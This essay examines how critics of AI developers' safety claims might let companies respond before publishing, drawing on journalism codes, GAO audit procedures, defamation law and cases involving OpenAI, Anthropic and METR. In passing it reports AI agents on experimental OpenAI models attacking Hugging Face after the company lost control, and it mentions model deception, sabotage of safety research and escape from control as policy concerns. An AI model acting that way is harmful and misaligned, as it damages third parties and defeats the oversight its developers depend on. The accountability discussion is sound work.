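# Giving AI developers a chance to respond before publishing criticism of their safety claims

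## What critics publish and what a developer can be shown first

Companies that build advanced AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, publish statements about how dangerous their models are and what they do to contain the danger. Journalists, campaign groups and researchers check some of these statements and publish criticism when one looks false or its evidence looks weak. Journalism and auditing both have established procedures for letting the subject of a critical finding respond. Criticism of AI developers is newer, and some critics borrow from both fields while others borrow from neither.

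A critic who finds a statement in a developer's document that seems wrong must decide whether to tell the developer, a regulator or nobody before publishing. The developer knows far more about its own model than any outsider does, so its answer may save the critic from a bad mistake. But advance notice also gives the developer time to prepare a defence and a chance to pressure the critic to soften or drop the finding.

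### Safety claims and the documents that hold them

A safety claim is a developer's public statement about a model's risks, its safeguards or the developer's compliance with its own safety policy. Many such claims appear in system cards, the documents developers publish with their models to report tests and safeguards. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and stated in the system card that certain extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cybersecurity risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. The company maintained that its tests had found no such autonomy in the model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

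A risk report is a developer's written argument that its models pose a stated level of risk. Anthropic published one in August 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged in it that AI had sped up its research considerably, but estimated that the pace had less than doubled.

A safety policy commits a developer to particular precautions once a model becomes capable of particular harms. Nolan reports that OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, calls for special safeguards against behaviour such as deception or the sabotage of safety research when a model has high cybersecurity risk. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach that category. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, concluded that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards its own policy required.

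OpenAI answered that the group had misread the policy, though it called the policy's wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on stand-in tests. The two sides were therefore arguing over what one sentence meant and how much evidence supported another. Critics should expect many disputes like this because, as Cotra (2026) complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Only the developer can explain what it meant by an unclear claim, so its answer matters more than usual, but the answer also deserves less trust because the developer can choose the meaning after the fact.

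False claims now carry legal risk under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. The law forbids developers of the largest models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they handle it. It also forbids those with revenues above $500 million to make such statements about compliance with their own safety policies. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation (AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) is an archive copy of the statute), and only the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can sue for them. In November 2026 he sued OpenAI under unfair-competition and nuisance statutes. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company's assurances about its safeguards misled customers and the public.

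SB 53 exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Legislators added this exemption by amendment, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A developer that repeats a claim after a critic has sent it contrary evidence will probably have more trouble pleading good faith, so advance notice can have legal consequences. The ban also covers only some safety claims. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, through weapons assistance, unsupervised cyberattacks and other serious crimes, or a model's escape from control. A false claim about how a chatbot treats distressed teenagers would fall outside the ban. SB 53 has nonetheless inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according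 to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve others (2026).

### What each kind of critic can see, and what it owes

Most outside assessors of AI companies work from publicly available information and products. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that such material rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result.

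Reporters also have material from their sources. Their professional codes generally require them to offer the developer a chance to respond. This can conflict with their duty to protect sources, since a sufficiently detailed allegation may reveal to a company which employee talked. SB 53 protects safety staff who take certain concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate, but it does not list the press among those recipients.

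A watchdog group can work by comparing published documents, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's rating of a model and OpenAI's promise about models with that rating. Such a group has no contract with the developer, and no professional code requires it to contact the developer before publishing. Raters grade several developers on a common scale and must treat them equally, so a rater that lets one company contest a draft grade has to let the others do so too.

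Independent researchers and forum writers can run a released model themselves to check whether it behaves as the system card describes. Their obligations to the developer depend mostly on the customs of their field or website. They may also face legal trouble for probing a company's product, and Brundage and colleagues want policymakers and developers to set up safe harbours for good-faith safety research.

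A contracted evaluator is an outside body that assesses a developer under an agreement giving it non-public access, whether or not anyone pays it. One example is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access", explaining that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work.

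The August risk report shows why such access matters. In the private version, Brinsa writes, Anthropic's central estimate of the research speed-up was just below two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". A watchdog with only the public text could not have known this, but METR did, and it published a partial disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models had been low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

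According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant access under individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting work.

### The ladder from a later reply to a veto

A right of reply is the subject's opportunity to answer criticism, before publication or alongside it. The term covers very different practices, and the table lists what a developer may receive, from least to most.

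| What the developer gets | What it learns before publication | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| A reply after publication | Nothing | Nothing in the first version; it can ask for a correction |
| A request for comment | The topic, and roughly when the piece will appear | It can add a statement of its own |
| A list of allegations | Each significant charge | It can rebut each charge, and may persuade the critic to drop one |
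| A factual check | The critic's statements of fact, without the conclusions | It can correct errors of fact |
| The whole draft | The evidence, argument, tone and conclusions | Whatever it can persuade the critic to alter |
| A redaction right | The whole draft | It can remove confidential information without the critic's consent |
| A veto | The whole draft | It can stop publication |

A forum writer who posts without warning leaves the developer to answer in the comments or on its own blog, when readers may have moved on. A request for comment puts the answer into the first version, provided the answer comes in time. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reported Bonta's accusations for the news site CyberScoop and ended with a note that the site had asked OpenAI for comment. Nolan's article in Fortune included a statement from OpenAI, but Fortune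 revised the article the same day to move the statement higher and make clear in the headline that OpenAI disputed the charge. A developer that answers a request for comment gets space in the article but doesn't decide where its answer appears.

A developer can respond more usefully to a specific request. If a press office hears only that an article about SB 53 is coming, it can do little more than express general confidence that the company complies. If it sees the allegation that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked safeguards required by its cybersecurity rating, it can point to the passage about autonomy in the system card, and the critic can address the company's interpretation before publishing. Journalists call a full list of such allegations, sent with a deadline, a no-surprises letter.

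In a factual check, the developer sees the critic's factual claims, such as which rating the critic believes the model received or which tests the critic believes the company ran, but not the conclusions the critic draws from them. This ranks here as more revealing than a list of allegations because the developer works on the critic's own sentences, though one could argue that it reveals less. Brundage and colleagues want audits of AI companies to include "structured opportunities to correct factual errors" while keeping the company from unduly influencing the conclusions. Facts are easy to separate from conclusions when they concern dates and model names, but harder when they concern safety claims. The engineer who designed a stand-in test may regard it as a plain fact that the test measures autonomy, while the critic may dispute this.

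A developer that sees the whole draft also learns how much the criticism relies on each piece of evidence, and perhaps where that evidence came from. Auditors commonly show the audited body the whole draft, then publish its written answer, called the management response, with the final report. The developer can request changes, but the critic is free to refuse them.

A developer can redact or veto a critic's work only if a contract gives it that right. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic had a veto over another METR review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),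 and could have blocked it or cut any part of it. It did neither. The reviewers made minor revisions after Anthropic's feedback but changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic removed far more from the acceleration assessment, even though it had less power over it, probably because that assessment drew on extensive non-public data that Anthropic thought could help its competitors, while the other review was a light one based only on the internal risk report.

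### Four separate decisions

The lower five rungs differ in what the developer sees, and the top two in what it can do to the text. People who argue about "letting the company respond" tend to treat these as the same thing, so someone who objects to giving the company a veto ends up also opposing a phone call to it. A critic has to decide separately whether to give notice, how much to show, how long to wait, and who controls the final text.

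Whether a critic should give notice depends on what the developer might know and what it might do with the warning. Sometimes the developer knows less than a critic would expect. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for hosting AI models, for about two and a half days. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI's position is that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. A developer can be sincerely wrong about its own safeguards, and a critic who contacts it before publishing may then get a hazard fixed as well as a story checked. But the developer may also use the warning to publish its own version first.

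How much a critic should show the developer depends largely on what the critic has to protect. A watchdog group that worked only from published documents can send its whole draft without exposing a source. A reporter with a source inside the company may seriously harm that person by sending a single paragraph that is too specific, and would do better to send allegations that several people could have supplied.

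The notice period is the time between telling the subject about a critique and publishing the critique. A critic can give notice without waiting for an answer, as CyberScoop did. A reasonable period depends in part on how much the critic has sent. A press office can produce a statement in hours, but an engineer needs longer to check the conditions of a test against the records. Meanwhile, the developer's disputed claim stays up, and people may be relying on it when they decide whether to use the model.

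The other three choices do not determine who decides the final text. A critic can send the developer every page, wait a month and still keep full control of the wording. Under one intermediate arrangement, METR could not stop Anthropic's redactions, but it kept the right to disclose that they had happened and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. SB 53 has a similar rule for the safety documents that developers must publish. A company may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe the character of the redactions and justify them, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

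## How journalists put allegations to the people they write about

Investigative reporters tend to make these four decisions in much the same way. They warn the subject, send the allegations but not the article, wait a stated time for a reply, and keep control of the wording. They developed this routine for stories about politicians, companies and charities, and parts of it depend on the support of editors and lawyers.

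### Writing the letter and handling the answer

Reporters usually send a no-surprises letter when they have the evidence and the story is nearly ready. Much of the practical advice on writing one appears in *Seeking Comment for Your Investigation*, by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). The guide draws on interviews with reporters and a 2021 panel that included a media lawyer and the head of ethics at Thomson Reuters.

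The reporter first lists every statement in the draft that could damage the subject, including minor ones. This can expose gaps in the reporting. Alejandra Cancino, a reporter in Chicago, sought emergency-response data while preparing a story about elderly people trapped in public housing lifts, and the data strengthened the story.

Before sending the list, the reporter saves copies of any online evidence. Elie Guckert, a freelance who investigates far-right groups and authoritarian states, warns that subjects may change or delete web pages in the days before the deadline. A critic of an AI developer would want dated copies of the system card and safety policy, and records of the model's outputs, because the company can replace the model.

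The subject then needs enough detail to answer. In its *Guidance notes on Section Seven* (2021), Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, expects programme makers to supply sufficient information about "the arguments and evidence to be included in the programme". Alix Freedman of Thomson Reuters recommends that reporters use neutral wording, state what they understand to be true and ask the subject to correct it with evidence. In a letter to OpenAI about the Midas Project's allegation, a reporter might have cited the passages in the safety policy and the system card, and asked which safeguards the company had applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, or why it thought none were necessary. The letter should not reveal who supplied the information.

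GIJN also describes a less straightforward letter. South Africa's Sunday Times could not get an interview with a contractor whose public housing had collapsed in a mild storm. Its reporter wrote to him that there were "questions about the quality of the bricks", although the paper's own inspector had found the bricks excellent. The indignant contractor gave the interview and posed with his bricks. A critic who wants to learn whether an allegation is true shouldn't send one they believe to be false. The developer could also publish the letter.

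The right deadline depends on how much work the subject must do to answer. Under the BBC's guidelines, quoted in the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Best Practices* column, journalists consider the nature and complexity of the allegations, whether the subject already knew of them, and whether the public interest makes publication urgent. Will Fitzgibbon of the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists told GIJN that his notice periods range from a day to a month. His team allowed four weeks for the Panama Papers, its investigation of offshore companies. ProPublica, an American nonprofit newsroom, gave Justice Samuel Alito of the US Supreme Court from midday on a Friday in June 2023 until noon the following Tuesday to answer 18 questions. That period included a public holiday, but the reporters offered him more time. Alito did not reply to them and instead published a rebuttal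 in the *Wall Street Journal* before their story appeared.

The letter should not be the subject's first notice of the story. GIJN's panellists agreed that a letter sent without earlier questions could look like an ambush. Fitzgibbon likes to be able to show five earnest attempts to get a comment.

When an answer comes, the reporter has to check it. Charles Tobin, the lawyer on the panel, described subjects who send large numbers of irrelevant documents just before publication, either to buy time or to complain later that the reporter ignored them. He looked through one such bundle, judged it worthless and went ahead. Freedman warned against treating every denial as a lie, a mistake she said had caused trouble at every news organisation she had worked for. The people issuing a denial, she said, sometimes do not know the truth. This could easily happen at an AI company, where a press officer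 may not know what a research team found last week.

If the answer holds up, the reporter changes the story. ProPublica's editors say replies to their detailed questions have changed numerous stories. They substantially rewrote some and, on rare occasions, killed a story after learning new facts, they say. They give no numbers and are defending their own practice, but an admission that the newsroom nearly published something wrong is more believable than a general claim to be careful.

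The published story then has to represent the reply fairly, but need not print all of it. Ofcom asks for the substance of a response. Channel 4, a British broadcaster, tells its programme makers that they will often receive many pages of irrelevant material and need include only what is relevant and what fairness requires. If the subject refuses to comment, the programme should say so, and give the subject's reasons if leaving them out would be unfair. If the subject withdraws a reply, the broadcaster may still have learned a material fact from it that it cannot fairly ignore. Mother Jones' *Editorial Standards and Practices* commits the American magazine to noting a denial even when the subject did not give it directly to the reporter.

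### Why the draft usually stays in the newsroom

Few reporters will send the article itself. *What to Do When a Source Asks to See Your Unpublished Copy* (2020), a guide for science writers from The Open Notebook, reports that journalists overwhelmingly agree they cannot do so without a breach of integrity. Its writer once left a source out of an article because he would go on the record only if he could review the whole piece first.

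Journalists worry that people who see a draft will fight over its wording. The Center for Health Journalism's *Should you ever share a draft of your story with a source?* (2019) gives the example of a hospital chain that fears a story could halt its operations and makes drastic legal threats to get it changed. If the journalist sends a list of allegations instead, the subject can contest the same facts without seeing the adjectives, the headline or the order of the argument.

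Journalists in the United States also have legal reasons not to show drafts to sources. In 2012 a *Washington Post* reporter let the University of Texas at Austin suggest changes to an article about a test designed there, and another publication obtained the emails under the state's public-records law. The Student Press Law Center's *Send a pre-publication draft of your story to a source?* (2012) used the episode to explain how sharing drafts could hurt a reporter in court. A reporter who sometimes shows drafts to sources may look negligent for not having shown one to the person suing for libel. Written comments on a draft may later be used to prove that the reporter ignored a warning. Showing unpublished work to outsiders may also forfeit the reporter's privilege, the legal right to withhold unpublished material and the identity of confidential sources. Student journalists at Northwestern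 University lost it when they sent internal memos about a possible wrongful conviction to the prisoner's defence lawyers, and a judge ordered them to give the memos to prosecutors.

These arguments are mainly about protecting the publisher. The one about warnings is also weaker than it seems, because a written reply to a no-surprises letter can contain the same warning. The arguments also don't rule out showing the subject a small part of the text. The Student Press Law Center says that reading back quotations, or going over limited technical passages with an expert, is generally safer. Channel 4 sometimes allows a restricted viewing to check facts, for example when a subject has given its programme makers exclusive access, as long as the channel keeps editorial control. Similarly, a critic who is unsure how a developer ran a test could reasonably send the developer only the paragraph describing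 it.

### What the codes require, and when reporters may skip the letter

The most formal of the main rules is in Section Seven of Ofcom's Broadcasting Code. When a programme "alleges wrongdoing or incompetence or makes other significant allegations", the broadcaster should normally give the people concerned "an appropriate and timely opportunity to respond" (Ofcom, 2017). Ofcom classes this as a practice to follow, which ranks below its binding rule against unjust or unfair treatment. A broadcaster breaches the code by skipping the practice only if unfairness results, and can still be unfair in some other way after following it.

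The code covers television and radio, but not newspapers, campaign groups or private individuals. Ofcom's consultation draft, *BBC Online Material Code* (2026), explains that a December 2025 update to the BBC's agreement with the British government extended the code's fairness standards to the BBC's online material.

The BBC's own Editorial Guidelines cover more cases. They presume a right of reply for anyone the BBC's output accuses of wrongdoing or incompetence, or subjects to a strong and damaging critique. Channel 4 has similar advice. The difference matters for AI developers because a critic may argue that the evidence behind a safety claim is weak without accusing anyone of misconduct. A reporter who looked only for accusations of wrongdoing might see no need to contact the company, even though the criticism could do it a good deal of harm.

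The United States has no equivalent press regulator. The Society of Professional Journalists tells journalists in its *Code of Ethics* to "diligently seek subjects of news coverage" so that those people can respond to criticism or allegations of wrongdoing. The society cannot enforce this, but many newsrooms have similar rules. Under ProPublica's *Code of Ethics*, reporters should make a "real effort" to get a response from anyone they portray negatively, allow a reasonable time for it, which may depend on urgency and competition, and explain in the story any failure to reach the person.

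Neither Ofcom nor the society lists exceptions alongside its rule, but Ofcom's "normally" allows for them, and journalists make them in practice. The clearest exception is for danger to people. Reporters who investigate violent groups or repressive governments may give very little notice, or none, because the subject could imprison or attack a source. Freedman also takes seriously the risk that a source will lose a job, but she does not put it on the same level. When Reuters investigates a company, it tells the company that Reuters reports on retaliation against sources, and Freedman says that often the retaliation then doesn't happen.

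A journalist may be justified in sending a short or vague letter if the subject could destroy evidence, though saving copies first often solves the problem. Guckert tells officials of authoritarian governments his basic findings but not the evidence for them, and does so as late as he can.

The subject of a story might also use the warning to ask a judge for an injunction to stop publication. English judges rarely grant one in a libel case if the publisher intends to prove the story true, but they are more willing to do so to protect private or confidential information. Giving notice is therefore riskier for a reporter who holds a developer's leaked documents than for one who has compared two published documents.

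Reporters who cannot safely send a letter asking for comment can still treat their subject fairly. Ellen Hume, a media development adviser, told the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) that they should include the most likely innocent explanation, taken from the subject's speeches, court statements or policies, and tell readers why they did not ask for comment.

### What the law rewards and what it refuses to compel

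English law gives publishers a reason to seek comment but does not require it. Albert Reynolds, a former Irish prime minister, sued the *Sunday Times* over an article suggesting that he had misled the Irish parliament. In *Reynolds v Times Newspapers* (1999), the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted that a newspaper could defend a story of public interest that it could not prove true if it had behaved responsibly. Lord Nicholls listed ten factors for judges to consider, including whether the newspaper had sought comment from the claimant, who might know things that others did not, and whether the article gave the gist of the claimant's side. He added that seeking comment would not always be necessary. The *Sunday Times* failed on this defence, largely because its article had left out the explanation Reynolds gave to parliament.

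Section 4 of the Defamation Act 2013 replaced the Reynolds defence. The publisher must show that the statement was on a matter of public interest and that the publisher reasonably believed publishing it was in the public interest. The judge considers all the circumstances and allows for editorial judgement. In *Serafin v Malkiewicz* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that a failure to invite comment would always at least deserve consideration and might be enough to defeat the defence, but that an invitation was not required. A critic who asked for comment and dealt honestly with the answer has much better evidence of reasonable belief than one who never asked.

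In 2008 the *News of the World* published details of Max Mosley's sexual activities without warning him. He won £60,000 for the invasion of privacy, then argued at the European Court of Human Rights that money could not restore his privacy and that Britain should require newspapers to notify people in advance, so that they could seek an injunction. In *Mosley v United Kingdom* (2011) the court declined to make notice compulsory. It reasoned that any such duty would need an exception for stories in the public interest, so a newspaper that believed it had such a story could still publish without notice. Only heavy penalties would make editors obey, and those would probably violate freedom of expression. The judges also worried about the effect on political reporting and serious investigations. Mosley's complaint was about privacy, so the court did not have to decide whether notice makes stories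 more accurate.

The American case concerned a different duty, that of printing a reply after publication. A Florida law gave any election candidate attacked by a newspaper the right to make it print a reply, free of charge and as prominently as the attack. Pat Tornillo, a union leader running for the state legislature, demanded this from the *Miami Herald* after critical editorials. The US Supreme Court unanimously struck the law down in *Miami Herald v Tornillo* (1974). It reasoned that printing replies takes up space and costs money, so editors might avoid criticising candidates. It also held that editors choose what goes into a newspaper and that the government may not take over that choice, even if the newspaper has room to spare.

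A duty to seek comment gives critics information before they publish and lets them decide how to use it. A duty to print a reply gives the subject space even if the answer is irrelevant or false, and it can apply after publication, too late to prevent a mistake. Some countries, including France under its press law of 1881, require publications to print replies. Ofcom's code is closer to a duty to seek comment, but it also requires programmes to represent the answer fairly. Someone who rejects compulsory replies, as the American court did, can therefore still think that critics ought to seek comment.

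### Vox and OpenAI's exit agreements

Vox's May 2024 reporting on OpenAI concerned former employees' freedom to dispute the company's safety claims, though it did not test a claim directly. On 17 May, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) described the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. It barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed, according to a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Those who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars.

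Vox asked OpenAI for comment but got no answer before publication. The company then sent a statement saying it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Vox added the statement to the article. The next day Altman acknowledged on X that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He wrote that it should never have been there, that the company had never used it, and that he had not known about it. Vox updated the article again.

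Piper had reported that OpenAI threatened people's equity. Without contradicting this, OpenAI replied that it had never carried out the threat. An employee deciding whether to sign could not have counted on that. If the statement had arrived in time, the article would have been more complete from the start, but its main finding would have stood.

Vox then looked into Altman's claim not to have known, and on 22 May it published a second article based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. In two cases it reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days, so the employee had a week to agree to stay silent or risk losing a possible fortune. The documents included incorporation papers, dated April 2023 and signed by Altman, for the company that handled OpenAI's equity. Business Insider recounted that these papers gave that company very broad powers to take equity back. Gizmodo took the documents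 to suggest that Altman did know. His signature shows that he had the chance to know, but chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely. As with its first article, Vox put the matter to OpenAI before publishing. OpenAI did not answer directly, and Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologized for the distress caused.

The company then changed its terms. In a memo seen by CNBC and quoted in *OpenAI Fallout*, a post on the forum LessWrong, it told former employees that it had not cancelled their vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also promised to remove the non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing ones. In June, a group of current and former AI company employees published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements still stopped them from voicing concerns. Platformer's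 *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that their specific allegations were thin and suggested that the agreements might explain this.

Publicity and leaked documents probably did more to change the agreements than the requests for comment did. But the requests gave OpenAI an early chance to answer, and former employees could hold it to the position it took in its late statement. Waiting longer before publishing the first article might have produced a fuller reply, but it might also have let the company announce new paperwork before anyone had read about the old paperwork.

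### A critic with no editor, lawyer or insurer

The argument from accuracy is stronger for someone working alone. An editor and perhaps a fact-checker read a newspaper article before its subject sees any of it, but a researcher's blog post may have had no other reader. The developer could be the first to notice that the researcher tested the wrong version of a model. A knowledgeable friend can do part of an editor's job by reading the researcher's letter before it is sent and the developer's reply.

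Critics who are not journalists can also adopt a professional code. The Project On Government Oversight, an American watchdog group, includes the SPJ's sentence about seeking out subjects for a response in its *Journalism Ethics Policy*.

People who are not journalists can also use the English defence. In *Economou v de Freitas* (2018), the Court of Appeal upheld it for a father who had given statements and interviews to the press about the prosecution of his daughter. The court did not expect him to make all the enquiries a professional reporter would, but he was supplying material to journalists who had their own duty to check it. Someone who publishes alone is closer to the journalist's position, and should expect a judge to ask why they didn't contact the company.

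Other parts of the routine depend on having an institution behind you. Tobin advises letting lawyers talk to lawyers when there is a legal threat, which helps only a critic who has a lawyer. An insured newspaper can treat a threatening letter as routine, while an individual may withdraw a true criticism because even a successful defence would ruin them financially. Whether reporter's privilege protects a blogger varies by American state. A lone critic's promise to expose retaliation against a source will also frighten a company less than the same promise from Reuters. These differences are reasons to send less text and to be more careful with anything confidential. But they are weak reasons to send nothing when the criticism relies on public documents, because the company can still threaten to sue when it sees the published version.

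An independent critic often has more time than a newsroom. ProPublica allows competition to shorten a deadline, but a person comparing a system card with a safety policy often has no rival and no broadcast slot, and can give the developer's engineers a week to look up the test records. Channel 4 may waive the letter when the subject has already answered the allegation publicly and the programme can fairly reflect that answer. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex already contained the company's argument about long-range autonomy, so a critic could have described and answered it without contacting the company. A letter would still have been useful for asking about what the card left out, such as how the company read the ambiguous sentence in its policy.

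## How auditors obtain and publish management responses

Government auditors show their subjects much more than reporters do. They usually send the whole draft, including its conclusions, and publish the response with the final report. They can do this because the law protects them in ways it does not protect a newsroom or a blogger. Like reporters, auditors ask whether their claims are true, but they also ask what the audited body will do about the problems they found.

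In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examines federal spending and programmes for Congress. GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), usually called the Yellow Book, sets the rules for its own audits and for other auditors of federal, state and local programmes. It applies to performance audits begun on or after 15 December 2025, which assess how well a programme works. GAO's *Agency Protocols* (2019) describes how its staff deal with the agencies they audit.

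### From the first meeting to the draft

Before an audit begins, GAO normally sends the agency a letter giving the subject and main questions, and expects an opening meeting within 14 calendar days. Agencies sometimes miss this target, and GAO (2020) reported to Congress on the Defense Department's past difficulty in meeting it.

The auditors then compare what they find with a criterion, a statement of what should be happening. The criterion can be a law or a technical standard, but GAO also lists the audited body's own goals, policies and procedures. The Midas Project used this last kind of criterion when it criticized OpenAI.

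Auditors also check their own work before relying on the agency to check it. GAO's *Report Content*, the Yellow Book's guidance on what goes into a report, suggests that an experienced auditor from outside the audit compare the facts, figures and dates with the evidence and make sure the conclusions follow from it. It also advises against adjectives and adverbs that imply criticism the evidence does not support.

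After GAO's staff finish collecting and analysing data, they hold a closing meeting with the agency, called the exit conference, to confirm that their key facts are current, correct and complete. They may give the agency a written Statement of Facts. They may also discuss preliminary conclusions and possible recommendations, but they do not provide these in writing, so the meeting is mainly a factual check. Officials who have not yet read the conclusions have less reason to dispute a fact just because they dislike the conclusion it supports. Rules for financial analysts similarly separate facts from conclusions.

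GAO then sends the agency the draft report in a locked file. It generally allows 7 to 30 calendar days for comment, depending on when Congress needs the report and how much GAO and the agency have already discussed. The U.S. Code's *Availability of draft reports* allows more than 30 days only if the agency persuades the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, that the extra time is necessary and likely to produce a more accurate report.

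The members of Congress who asked for the audit can get the draft at the same time as the agency, so an agency that persuades the auditors to drop a finding knows that those members may have the earlier version. If GAO fears a leak, it can require officials to read the draft with its staff present. The officials may take notes, but they give their comments at the meeting and return every copy.

GAO does not ask for comments if revealing an investigation's results could endanger individuals or their confidentiality, if early disclosure could compromise the work, or if the product mostly repeats earlier GAO work. Reporters make similar exceptions. GAO's criminal investigators skip the opening and closing meetings because early warning could lead someone to destroy evidence, but they brief the agency before publishing.

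The investigators also test the security of agencies' systems. If they find a serious weakness, they tell the agency shortly after the test, before the findings become public. A researcher who finds a way around a model's safeguards has the same reason to warn the developer early, whether or not they share their draft.

### The response and the auditor's reply to it

Under *Obtaining the Views of Responsible Officials*, part of GAO's Yellow Book, auditors should obtain and report the audited body's views on the findings, conclusions and recommendations, along with any corrective action it plans. GAO wants each agency to give a single position, state how far it agrees with the main findings, and explain any disagreement. A critic who asks an AI developer for the company's position and the name of the team that checked it is less likely to get an uninformed denial from the press office.

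Auditors prefer written comments. If officials respond only orally, the auditors write a summary, ask the officials to confirm its accuracy, and include it in the report. GAO does not reproduce technical comments, which correct facts or suggest editorial changes, so readers cannot see every small correction that the audited agency obtained.

The rules on disagreement are the most useful ones for critics. When the comments conflict with the draft, the auditors must assess whether the comments are valid. If they are valid and "supported by sufficient, appropriate evidence", the auditors change the report as necessary. If the auditors still disagree, they explain why in the report. GAO will listen to further explanations from an agency that disagrees, but if those could materially affect the report, the agency must supply any available documents at the same time so that the auditors can check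 them.

The law also requires GAO's final report to disclose any significant change to a finding, conclusion or recommendation that resulted from an agency's comments, and to give the reasons for it. Newspaper readers, by contrast, usually can't tell when the subject's reply has changed a story. An independent critic could easily adopt GAO's rule by adding a note that the developer saw the draft and that one allegation was dropped or narrowed as a result.

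A dispute over the F-35 fighter shows how readers can use a published disagreement. In April 2017 GAO estimated from past test data that the aircraft's developmental testing could take 12 more months, while programme officials expected five. GAO recommended that the Defense Department use historical data to reassess the cost of finishing the work, and complete the testing before asking contractors for proposals on the next upgrade. The department disagreed with both recommendations. GAO reported the disagreement and replied that it still considered the recommendations valid. The last developmental test flight was in April 2018, much closer to GAO's estimate. Both estimates were on record, so readers could later see which was better, though one case cannot show how often auditors are right.

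If an agency refuses to comment on a report, or doesn't do so within a reasonable time, the auditors may publish it without the agency's comments and say that it provided none. Federal law goes further for GAO, whose reports "may not be delayed because the agency does not comment" in time. Public inquiries without such a deadline can wait a long time for replies.

GAO typically reproduces an agency's written comments in an appendix and gives its own position in the report. GAO has the last word, but the agency can make its case in its own words and usually at full length, which newspapers rarely allow. GAO posts most of its reports on its website, though the congressional requester may delay a report's release for up to 30 days after receiving it.

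Auditors who leave out confidential information must say so and explain why. GAO also requires them to consider whether the omission could distort the results or hide improper practices, and to reword the report if it might mislead readers. METR could disclose Anthropic's redactions only because the company had given it permission. Auditors can also send a fuller, restricted version to the people responsible for acting on it. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI audits, with redacted reports for the public and full ones for company boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators.

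### Agreeing the facts first, or replying afterwards

The National Audit Office, which audits British central government on behalf of Parliament, puts more weight on agreement. It sends departments its drafts and tries to settle the facts with them before publishing, but its head decides the conclusions. MPs on the Public Accounts Committee then question senior officials about the report. If the department has already accepted the facts, officials cannot spend the hearing disputing them. The government later responds formally to the committee's own recommendations.

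Agreed facts would also be valuable in arguments about AI safety claims. But unlike a department, which must eventually appear before the committee, an AI developer doesn't have to answer to anyone, so it could withhold agreement for months with little consequence. A critic who wants agreed facts should set a deadline, as GAO does, and when it passes, publish a list of the points still in dispute.

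In the United States, an inspector general is a watchdog inside a federal agency who reports to both Congress and the agency's head. The U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* requires inspectors general to post recommendations for corrective action online within three days of submitting them to the agency head in final form. If an inspector general reports an especially serious problem, the agency head has seven calendar days to pass the report to Congress and may attach comments, but has no right to hold the report back until they are ready.

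Private companies have a separate right to respond under section 5274 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2023. The *NDAA Notice* from the Justice Department's inspector general (DOJ OIG) explains that the office must notify any business or non-governmental organisation that it specifically identifies in a published audit, evaluation, inspection or other non-investigative report. The organisation then has 30 days from publication to respond in writing to each reference. If an inspector general published an audit of how an agency used a chatbot and named the developer, the developer would have this right, but only after publication.

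The duty also applies when the report says nothing critical. Inspectors general routinely cite the standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), so each citation could require a notice. Their coordinating council, CIGIE (2023), wrote that it understood the institute did not want or need these notices. The broadcasting and press rules, which apply when coverage is critical or alleges wrongdoing, are more sensible for AI critics. Under them, somebody comparing five developers would not need to write to one mentioned only as background.

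### What protects the auditor

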